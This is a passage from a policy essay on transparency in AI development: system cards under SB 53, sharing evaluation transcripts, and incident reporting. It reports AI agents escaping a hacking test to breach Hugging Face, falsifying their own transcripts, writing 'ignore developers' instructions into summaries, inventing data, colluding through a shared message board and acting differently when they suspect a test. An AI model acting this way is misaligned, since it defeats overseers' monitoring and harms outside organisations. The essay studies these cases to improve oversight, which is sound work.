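The missing assessment is harder to explain. OpenAI writes in the same document that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it did so for Astra, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessment and its result. If it did not, it seems to have departed from its own framework, which SB 53 also forbids.

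OpenAI could answer that the card covers the substance under other headings. The Astra card does cover how well people can monitor the model and whether it takes unauthorised actions. A court would have to decide whether this amounts to a summary of the risk. Only California's Attorney General can bring a case under this part of the law, so The Midas Project can publish its analysis but can't sue.

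A similar dispute arose in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cyber risk. The Midas Project said that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous", and interpreted its own framework as requiring the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods (Fortune, 2026).

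### Forms that companies write for themselves

These disputes resemble the outcome an LHCb convener expected from compulsory preservation, where people would enter whatever the system accepted. Companies have even more freedom than his analysts would have had. The analysts would have had to fill in a form someone else designed, whereas SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover and lets each company decide what to promise.

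Anthropic may have used this freedom. Gallagher writes that shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a new framework to comply with it. The framework defined risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. The company's more detailed safety policy stayed voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's central commitment, which was to pause development if it could not meet its own safety standards. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, and Anthropic might describe the two documents differently. But OpenAI also has one framework for the law and another, the Preparedness Framework, for its own approach. It says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

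Vague promises were common even before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well they defined the level of risk they would tolerate, and every company scored below 25%. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could measure.

SB 53 may make this worse, because it is easier to catch a company breaking a specific promise than a vague one. In August 2025 xAI wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to coding models. The conflict was visible because xAI had named a test and a number. If it had promised only to keep dishonesty at an "acceptable" level, no one could have shown a conflict, so a lawyer advising a company under SB 53 would probably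 recommend the vaguer wording.

Precise promises can also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because a different finding could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

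The penalties are too small to change this much. The maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, so the largest possible fine for one violation would have equalled

1 million / 20 billion = 0.005%

of a year's revenue, or about 26 minutes of sales. The bad publicity would probably cost more.

No one routinely checks the documents either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The organization is an advocacy group, but the accusations against OpenAI have so far followed this pattern.

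Still, the physicists' prediction fits the frameworks better than it fits the cards. A company that wanted only to comply could meet SB 53's reporting duty in a few pages, but OpenAI's card for Astra has more than 70. Customers and reputation presumably explain much of the extra length. The law also gave outsiders documents to check. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's card with the company's framework within two weeks of Astra's release because both were public, whereas an LHC analyst's broken code might go unnoticed until somebody needed it.

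One remedy is to have someone other than the companies write the standards. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. An auditor who only checked whether a company had followed its own vague framework would nearly always have to say yes. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues instead that SB 53 is right to prescribe so little, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring each company to name its own tests and limits. Ziosi and colleagues list how much detail to require in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

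## Sharing evaluation data

Readers of a system card can't see the process that produced a score. Somebody wrote the tasks, a program ran the model on them, and another program (or another AI model) decided which attempts passed. A mistake at any of these steps can change the score, and readers can't detect it from the card.

### From test items to scores

Evaluation data come in layers, and some are much riskier to release than others:

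| Layer | Who gains from release | What the developer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Test items, with their correct answers | Researchers and rivals, who can run the same test on other models | The test itself, if later models train on it |
| Scoring code | Anyone checking what counted as a pass | Some of the test's value, if models learn to satisfy the code |
| Settings, such as prompts, tools and time limits | Anyone comparing two scores | Very little, unless the prompts are valuable |
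| Transcripts of what the model did | Researchers who want to regrade the test or ask new questions of it | Test items, private data, dangerous details and trade secrets |
| Scores | Customers, officials and journalists | Reputation, if the scores are bad |

Evaluation settings take a few lines to report, and they can change a score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on the same multiple-choice test, depending on the software used to run it. The paper covers more than 200,000 results from papers, leaderboards and test logs. In 98% of them, the platform that ran the model was not recorded or was marked as unknown.

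Some of the evaluators may have recorded the platform without publishing it. But nobody gets sued for naming a platform, so legal risk can't explain most of these gaps. More likely, evaluators leave the information out because they face no penalty for doing so, as with undocumented LHC code.

Transcripts are the largest layer of evaluation data. Many tests now involve agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete log as having three parts: everything the agent received at the start, each step it took with the result, and its final answer with the grader's decision. If the log leaves out the instructions, a reader who sees the agent take a shortcut can't tell whether the instructions forbade it.

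### Regrading an airline test

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared agents on nine benchmarks. In one of them, TAU-bench Airline, an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran the same models with different scaffolds, meaning the prompts, tools and control loop around a model. One scaffold was written for TAU-bench Airline, and another, the Generalist, was meant for any task.

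The Generalist passed 30% of its attempts at tasks involving the airline's database, 13 percentage points below the specialised scaffold. A customer could reasonably have concluded that general-purpose agents are bad at airline work.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found a different reason in the published transcripts. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended. The Generalist often sent a closing message and stopped, which didn't count as an ending, so the grader ran on only 51% of the Generalist's attempts. The leaderboard recorded the rest as failures.

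If q is the share of ungraded attempts that deserved a pass, the correct score is

0.30 + 0.49 × q

Someone with only the score and the graded share would know that the answer lies between 30% and 79%. The leaderboard did not publish the graded share either. Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions through the benchmark's grading rule, without rerunning any agent, and got 43%. With this result, q is about 27% and the two scaffolds tie.

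The corrected score reflects a lenient grading rule as well as skill. When the correct solution to a task only involves looking up information, the benchmark passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged, and most of the gain came from these tasks. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. But the same rule already applied to the other scaffold, so the comparison between them is now fair.

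Researchers can also use transcripts to measure behavior that the test's designers never scored. Kirgis and colleagues used logs from the same benchmark to count how often a persistent customer talked the agent into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The comparison used 13 tasks and an AI judge, so the exact ratio may be off, but an airline would still want to know about the difference before choosing a model.

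A published limit in particle physics is similar to a bare evaluation score, because a theorist can't convert it into a limit on a different theory. She can do that with the full statistical model. Transcripts allow more reanalysis than a statistical model does, because a researcher can change the grading rule, much as a physicist with the recorded collisions can change the criteria for selecting them. Transcripts also reveal more than a statistical model, since the one behind the Higgs discovery contains event counts and uncertainties but no individual collisions.

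The nearest equivalent in AI would be a table with the result of every attempt at every task and a note of whether the grader ran, without any of the text. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the airline benchmark's 50 tasks. They used a strict score, the chance that an agent passes a task five times out of five, which averaged 20.8% over 13 models. On the 25 sound tasks it was 40.0%. The average over the faulty tasks, x, must therefore satisfy

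(40.0 + x) / 2 = 20.8

which gives x = 1.6%. The agents almost never passed the faulty tasks consistently. With a list of faulty tasks and a table of results, anyone could make this correction in a minute. With only the 20.8%, they would know that the corrected score was somewhere between 0 and 41.6%.

The team began by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing some of them was bound to raise the average score. But the team also checked the tasks by hand, and another group had independently found many of the same faults. The team needed transcripts to find the faults, so a table without text can't entirely replace transcripts.

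### Tests that stop working once published

A published AI test can end up in the next model's training data and inflate its score, whereas publishing an LHC analysis has no effect on later collisions. An agent may also look up the answers during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task.

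HAL therefore encrypts its transcripts but publishes the decryption script and passphrase on its website. This keeps the text away from programs that automatically collect training data while still letting anyone read it. The method takes almost no effort and seems worth copying, but the protection ends once somebody posts the decrypted files elsewhere.

A developer that publishes a good safety test may therefore have to write another one. Physicists who share their data risk others publishing a discovery first, but they can still use the same detector to collect more data.

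Models can also recognise a test that they have never seen. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports that models often remark that they are in an evaluation and guess what it is testing.

Suspecting a test is not the same as acting on the suspicion. But if a model suspects one in most runs, few are left to show how it behaves when the thought doesn't come up. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 1% of the rest. To see ten examples, an evaluator would need

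10 / (0.10 × 0.01) = 10,000

test runs.

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than when making similar decisions in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that it was a test made no significant difference. Telling them the true objective changed the success rate substantially, and telling them a false one changed it substantially in the opposite direction.

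Newer models may need less information about a test to change their behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may not conflict with OpenAI's.

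A model can infer from an artificial situation that it is probably being tested, even if the test is secret. But publishing a test can also teach the model the test's objective, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that learning the objective changes the score more than recognizing a likely test does. A model trained on a published safety test could pass it without behaving any better in use.

### Cleaning transcripts

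Deleting the test items from a transcript doesn't necessarily make it safe to publish. If an agent succeeds in a test of hacking or biology, the transcript may contain a working method. Even a failed attempt can be sensitive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept trying to cheat, and it set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This did no damage, but a full transcript could give an attacker ideas about those systems. AISI published a general description of the case.

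Records of real use also raise a privacy problem. Half of Hsu and Arnesen's comparison concerns decisions that agents made in production, where the agents presumably had access to users' files and messages. An outsider repeating that half would need material that OpenAI can't simply hand over.

Somebody has to search the agent transcripts for all this before release, and the transcripts are long. The first version of HAL contained 21,730 runs and 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 115,000 tokens per run. At a normal pace, one run would take almost six hours to read, and reading them all would take one person more than 60 working years. The actual time is probably much shorter, because agents usually resend the earlier conversation at every step and a reader could skip the repeats.

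An AI model can do a first pass for far less. Kapoor and colleagues list September 2025 prices of $0.10 to $15 per million input tokens. At those prices, feeding all the transcripts to a model once would cost between $250 and $37,500. Running the agents cost about $40,000.

The difficulty is that the model can miss private content. If one transcript in 200 contains something that should stay private and the check catches 98% of these, it would miss about two of HAL's transcripts. That may be tolerable if the worst case is a stray e-mail address, but not if it is instructions for making a weapon. Screening HAL's transcripts was also easier than screening an AI company's would be, because HAL used public benchmarks and its airline customers were simulated.

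### What developers and researchers have shared

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic hoped the exercise would help "establish production-ready best practices".

Each company ran its own tests, so neither had to publish them or hand over the answers, though the prompts did pass through the other company's servers. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. The Claude models followed their operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them. On questions meant to provoke made-up answers, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's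 o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up.

OpenAI warned against reading the results as a ranking. For one test, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models fail, and the company then replayed those conversations to Claude. This favours Claude, which may have different weak points. In another test, Claude seemed less resistant to jailbreaks than o3, but the two were on par once OpenAI allowed for errors by the automatic grader. Readers could not have found these errors from the scores, and learned of them because OpenAI looked for them and reported them.

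Academic groups have released far more raw data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that HAL's data had grown to 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds by October 2026. The paper reused these runs to study how well leaderboards separate a model's quality from its scaffold's. Some well-known coding leaderboards, such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, also publish logs.

The HAL transcripts needed their own documentation. The grader checked an agent's result by carrying out the correct actions in the same simulated database, and the software recorded those actions as the agent's. Liu found such actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed a perfect solution. A company that trained a model on these records would have trained it partly on the grader's actions, and a researcher who counted the agents' actions would have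 included the grader's. Physicists have the same problem with files when nobody remembers how they were made.

Within five weeks of Liu's report, HAL's maintainers confirmed the grading problem, the misattributed actions and a third error that had doubled the reported cost of many runs. They added warnings to the website but left the archived numbers unchanged. In October 2025, Kapoor and colleagues had planned to keep improving HAL for two years, but its code repository was archived by July 2026. Correcting old results now means new work on a finished project, and as at CERN, there is little incentive to do it.

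Different tools also store results in different formats, of which Batzner and colleagues counted 31. They offer a common format and programs that convert the output of three widely used testing frameworks into it. By May 2026 their repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. They estimate that rerunning everything in it would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the extra expense of agents. But most of the repository's data are total scores, and results for each test item are optional.

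AISI developed Inspect, one of the three frameworks, and makes it freely available. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses Inspect to run 40 hacking challenges, then analyses the logs to check whether the test itself worked properly. In June 2026 AISI also released parts of the other software behind its evaluations.

Published logs may not contain what a later researcher needs. *Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a standard that packages the record of each run with the rule used to score it. According to Liu, *Rollout Cards* examined 50 public code repositories and found none that reported failed or skipped runs. Incomplete records, such as HAL's missing grades, were common.

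### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Much of the debate on AI safety in 2026 has been about having independent bodies verify what companies claim. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates their failures, thinks this is premature. Cotra argues that the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra thinks the field first needs much more evidence, which companies and outside investigators should publish in enough detail for readers to draw their own conclusions.

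Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn from one another. Their staff already read rivals' system cards for practical ideas, and sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the discussion. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one and publish only its verdict.

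HAL is good evidence for the benefit of outside scrutiny. Its makers are experts on evaluation who had analysed their own logs, and one outsider still found three errors they had missed. The audit of HAL and one other leaderboard took a few days. The evidence that companies would learn from each other comes mainly from Cotra's conversations with their researchers, although OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests had covered situations its own did not, such as whistleblowing.

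METR has itself found full openness difficult. In August 2026 it published an investigation of how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. The report explained METR's methods but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra says that perfect transparency is impossible because staff time is limited and companies' confidential information has to be removed, but that a careful reader's interpretation would be about as good as the author's. Even if that is true, a reader without the prompts and code can't repeat the analysis to look for the kind of mistake Liu found.

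The case for restricted access is strongest for test items that developers still use. Once an item is in a training set, nobody can take it back, and the test becomes less informative for both outside scientists and the company. Even someone who agrees with everything Cotra wants should prefer that next year's models don't train on this year's safety tests. Developers also have good reason to withhold transcripts that contain dangerous methods or users' data. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs by default, but they accept these concerns and suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

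Controlled access has a weakness of its own, which is that somebody has to choose the evaluators. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would be natural choices, including AISI and Apollo Research. Liu, a researcher at Shandong University with no part in HAL, might well not have made the list. (Outside bodies could hold the records and decide who sees them.)

None of these reasons applies to the settings, the share of attempts graded, or a table of results without the text. Liu proposes publishing the graded share beside every score. "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have warned readers about the Generalist without revealing any test items.

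### Whether shared tools repay the contributor

Good software makes keeping records worthwhile for an evaluator. Before HAL, setting up a benchmark could take someone a week, and running it could take weeks more. HAL's software cut both to hours and logged every call to the model. The evaluator gets the transcripts without extra work, as LHCb analysts get documentation from their central production system. She also has a reason to keep them, because if the grader is wrong, she can regrade the old runs without paying for new ones.

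Regrading can also produce wrong scores. When Liu used newer grading software on four old files from another benchmark, the scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points because the software misread how the runs were set up. The software warned about individual steps but still printed a score. Evaluators therefore have to keep the old grading code along with the transcripts.

But an evaluator who keeps the records private gets all these benefits too. The same is true of REANA's benefits in physics, but less true of pyhf's, which come largely from outsiders running the published models. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good that no organisation has enough reason to build alone. They reward significant contributions with co-authorship, and their paper has 48 authors. A doctoral student can put that on her CV, but an AI company gains much less from it, and five companies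 make 23 of the 24 systems that appear most often in the repository.

Companies benefit from outside scrutiny because outsiders find mistakes for free. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability by 16%, and a company will happily correct an error like that. It has less reason to invite people to look for errors that make a model seem safer than it is. These errors matter most to outsiders, and better logging software does not make a company more willing to expose them.

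## Reporting and preserving incident records

A company has less to gain from publishing an incident record than from publishing a system card, which can help sell a model, or keeping evaluation logs, which let it regrade its own tests. A published incident record mostly gives customers, critics and opposing lawyers a reason to think worse of the company. Other developers benefit because they can check their own systems for the same weakness without embarrassment. The company itself can learn nearly everything it needs from the record while keeping it private.

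Companies should therefore disclose incidents mainly when they expect outsiders to find out anyway. The biggest case of 2026 fits that prediction fairly well.

### The Hugging Face breach

Over a weekend in July 2026, an intruder got into several internal systems at Hugging Face, the site for sharing models and datasets, and the company's own monitoring detected the breach. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had run the entire attack and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

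The models belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards switched off, when the agents escaped from the test environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the agents to the breach the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and published its preliminary findings on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), five days after Hugging Face's own announcement.

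More details came out over the next five weeks. Three days after the admission, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details for others to study (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*). On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. Its 37-page report appeared on 26 August, together with a 91-page analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research (Fortune, 2026).

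According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. The earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own handling of the breach were out of scope. The investigators worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

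OpenAI still published far more than most companies do after a security failure. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident publicly and called in law enforcement, so staying silent would have been risky.

A better test is an incident that no outsider has noticed. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had been writing to a dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

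Some critics thought the July admission was good for OpenAI. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He has a point, since a story about models that are too clever to contain also advertises their abilities. If companies care about this publicity, they will be more willing to disclose dramatic incidents than dull ones, such as a model quietly making up missing figures.

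### What the law required

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both require developers to report some incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, gives the Californian deadlines. The European deadlines come from the code of practice. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, summarises the code in its index of companies' safety practices.

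| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | A "critical safety incident": three kinds require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
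| First report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Later reports | None required | Every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolution |
| Keeping records | No rule for incident logs | Five years |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

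For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the European maximum is $600 million, or 600 times the Californian one.

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The wording of the law makes this understandable. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, split it into three conditions, all of which must hold:

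- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, where a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, since the test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were unsure about the first because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August report makes it seem more likely that the first condition was met, because it describes agents researching how to falsify their own transcripts and some succeeding on a small scale.

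The third condition is the hardest to meet. A limited theft of data causes far less than a billion dollars of damage, even if it shows that a model could do worse. Arnold and Llerena object that officials usually need a detailed report to judge whether an incident meets such a condition, while the law requires a report only if it does. Even then, the report can contain little more than the date and a brief summary.

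New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the result would probably have been the same there. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law than his original bill, which the governor had vetoed.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the breach was reportable under the European rules, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. The European Commission later confirmed that it had discussed recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CTech. Fear of a fine probably played little part in OpenAI's decision to inform the office, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

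Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable. One reason is that the European definition also depends on harm. If OpenAI had stopped the same agents an hour before they reached another company's servers, European regulators would probably have had no right to a report, even though the failure inside OpenAI would have been nearly identical.

### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 16 September, OpenAI published six more incidents and a procedure for disclosing others. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

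- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- Models in training set out to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for exposed passwords to online services, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
- Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
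- Models in separate training exercises exchanged questions and answers through a shared internal system.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public sites so that other agents could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files.

Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams review. If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days. Complex cases, which generally involve other companies, take longer, though OpenAI may issue a first notice early. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can take the matter to senior leaders.

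Several of these incidents are undramatic and mildly embarrassing, and no outsider seems to have forced OpenAI to publish them. That counts against the view that companies disclose only what they cannot hide. But OpenAI published them less than two weeks after the wiki story, when it badly needed to look open.

The deadlines are also less strict than they appear because they don't cover incidents that nobody flags. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, so some of the behaviour may have gone unnoticed for months. Nobody outside OpenAI can fine it for missing a deadline, so it may well publish late, as the LHC collaborations have.

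OpenAI has also asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. According to Constantin, OpenAI defines these narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, but of the six September incidents, probably only the search for exposed passwords would. OpenAI is therefore voluntarily disclosing more than it wants the law to require, and could stop disclosing the extra incidents at any time.

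Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding the current laws would be more durable.

### Near misses

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published a more demanding set of proposals. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

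1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something. (Hugging Face could not tell.)
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which protect those who report in good faith from some of the consequences.
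7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and events that caused harm as incidents, but says experts have not agreed on how to define an AI incident.

OpenAI had at least three near misses before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and others getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to agents using a message board to move through the network. They decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal system,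 the security team opened an incident, closed some of the holes and later let the tests resume.

If a law had required a report of each near miss within 15 days, the report on the first unauthorised internet access, on 26 May, would have been due by 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The report on the June alarm would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. A regulator would also have had to read the report, understand it and act, so the law might well not have prevented this breach.

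But the duty to report near misses could have helped inside OpenAI. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board, although other staff had come across it in May and June. To meet the duty, the company would have needed somebody to collect near misses in one place, and that person might have noticed that the three events were related.

Other developers could also have used the warning. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's admission. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in early August the UK AI Security Institute said it had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Several companies apparently had the same problem at about the same time, and they learned of one another's experience only after an outsider had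 been hacked.

Disclosing a near miss carries less legal risk than disclosing an accident because there is no victim to sue, but the lack of a victim also makes a near miss easier to hide. Hugging Face had its own evidence and a duty to warn its users. When an agent escapes and harms nobody, however, the only record is on the developer's computers.

### Keeping the logs

An incident record lasts only as long as the developer keeps it, and it can take a long time for anyone to understand what happened. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the record of that access by 25 June, before the June alarm. The October incident took about 11 months to become public, so a six-month limit on keeping logs could have erased the record of it by then.

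Investigators can recover a surprising amount from surviving logs. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The researchers who exposed the wiki posts rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, which had presumably been kept for ordinary reasons. Without that history, the episode might still be unknown.

Lost logs do more damage than the orphan analyses of particle physics, whose authors have moved on. The collision data and a published paper still exist, so a patient successor can often rebuild the analysis, or find the former student and ask her. After an agent's run ends, there is nobody to ask, and running the same model again will not reproduce the event. A model's output is partly random, and this event also depended on messages among some 1,200 agents. The log therefore serves as both the collision data and the analyst's notes.

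Repairs can also destroy evidence. OpenAI rebuilt the affected internal system in early July, which cleared the agents' message board. The underlying storage survived, but engineers dealing with an outage will not always think to keep a copy when nobody has yet proposed an investigation.

The SAFE proposal lists nine categories of evidence that developers should preserve after a reportable event, including the prompts, each step the agent took, its tool use, its permissions and any human approvals. Without such a list, a general duty to "keep records" would leave each company to decide what counts as a record. According to TinyFish, more than 120 organisations support the proposal. The Hugging Face investigation suggests three additions to the list.

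Investigators need the records of all the agents involved, because one agent's transcript may look harmless until somebody reads the messages it received. METR analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but notes that a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing.

The company also has to store the log where the agent can't change it. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated by making it look as if they had run a different command.

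Companies have to start preserving records before anyone recognises an incident. A rule that applies only after a reportable event, as in the SAFE proposal, does not protect a log that the company deleted the week before. Requiring companies to keep records of all tests of hacking ability for a minimum period, say two years, would avoid this.

Storage would not be a serious obstacle. OpenAI's test launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, and each produced 10 million tokens at about four bytes per token, the text would take up

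50,000 × 10,000,000 × 4 bytes = 2 terabytes

which is a sixteenth of DELPHI's open data from the 1990s. Training runs produce far more, and copies of the machines the agents used would add to the total, so a sensible rule might cover only the riskiest work. Legal exposure is probably the bigger deterrent, since a log that the company has deleted under its normal policy can't appear in court.

Retention rules can preserve a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down. Investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, in which some stated that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI has since found that the reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour. Senator Blumenthal warned OpenAI in a letter released by his office (2026) that changes the company was making would make such investigations harder.

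### Objections to wider duties

A law that covered every near miss could produce more reports than officials could read, because almost any misbehaviour by an agent "could have" caused harm under some circumstances. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day and an agent exceeds its permissions in one of every 10,000. That is 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. If each takes an official an hour to review, one company's reports would keep more than 20 people busy, and a serious warning could easily get lost among the trivial ones.

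The number of reports depends on what counts as one incident. The agents' message board could count as one report or 1,200. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine less urgent events into periodic reports, which would turn the 36,500 into perhaps a dozen tables a year. Lawmakers could also require reports only when an agent crosses a security boundary, such as reaching the internet from a closed system. That rule would cover the May events but not an invented earnings figure.

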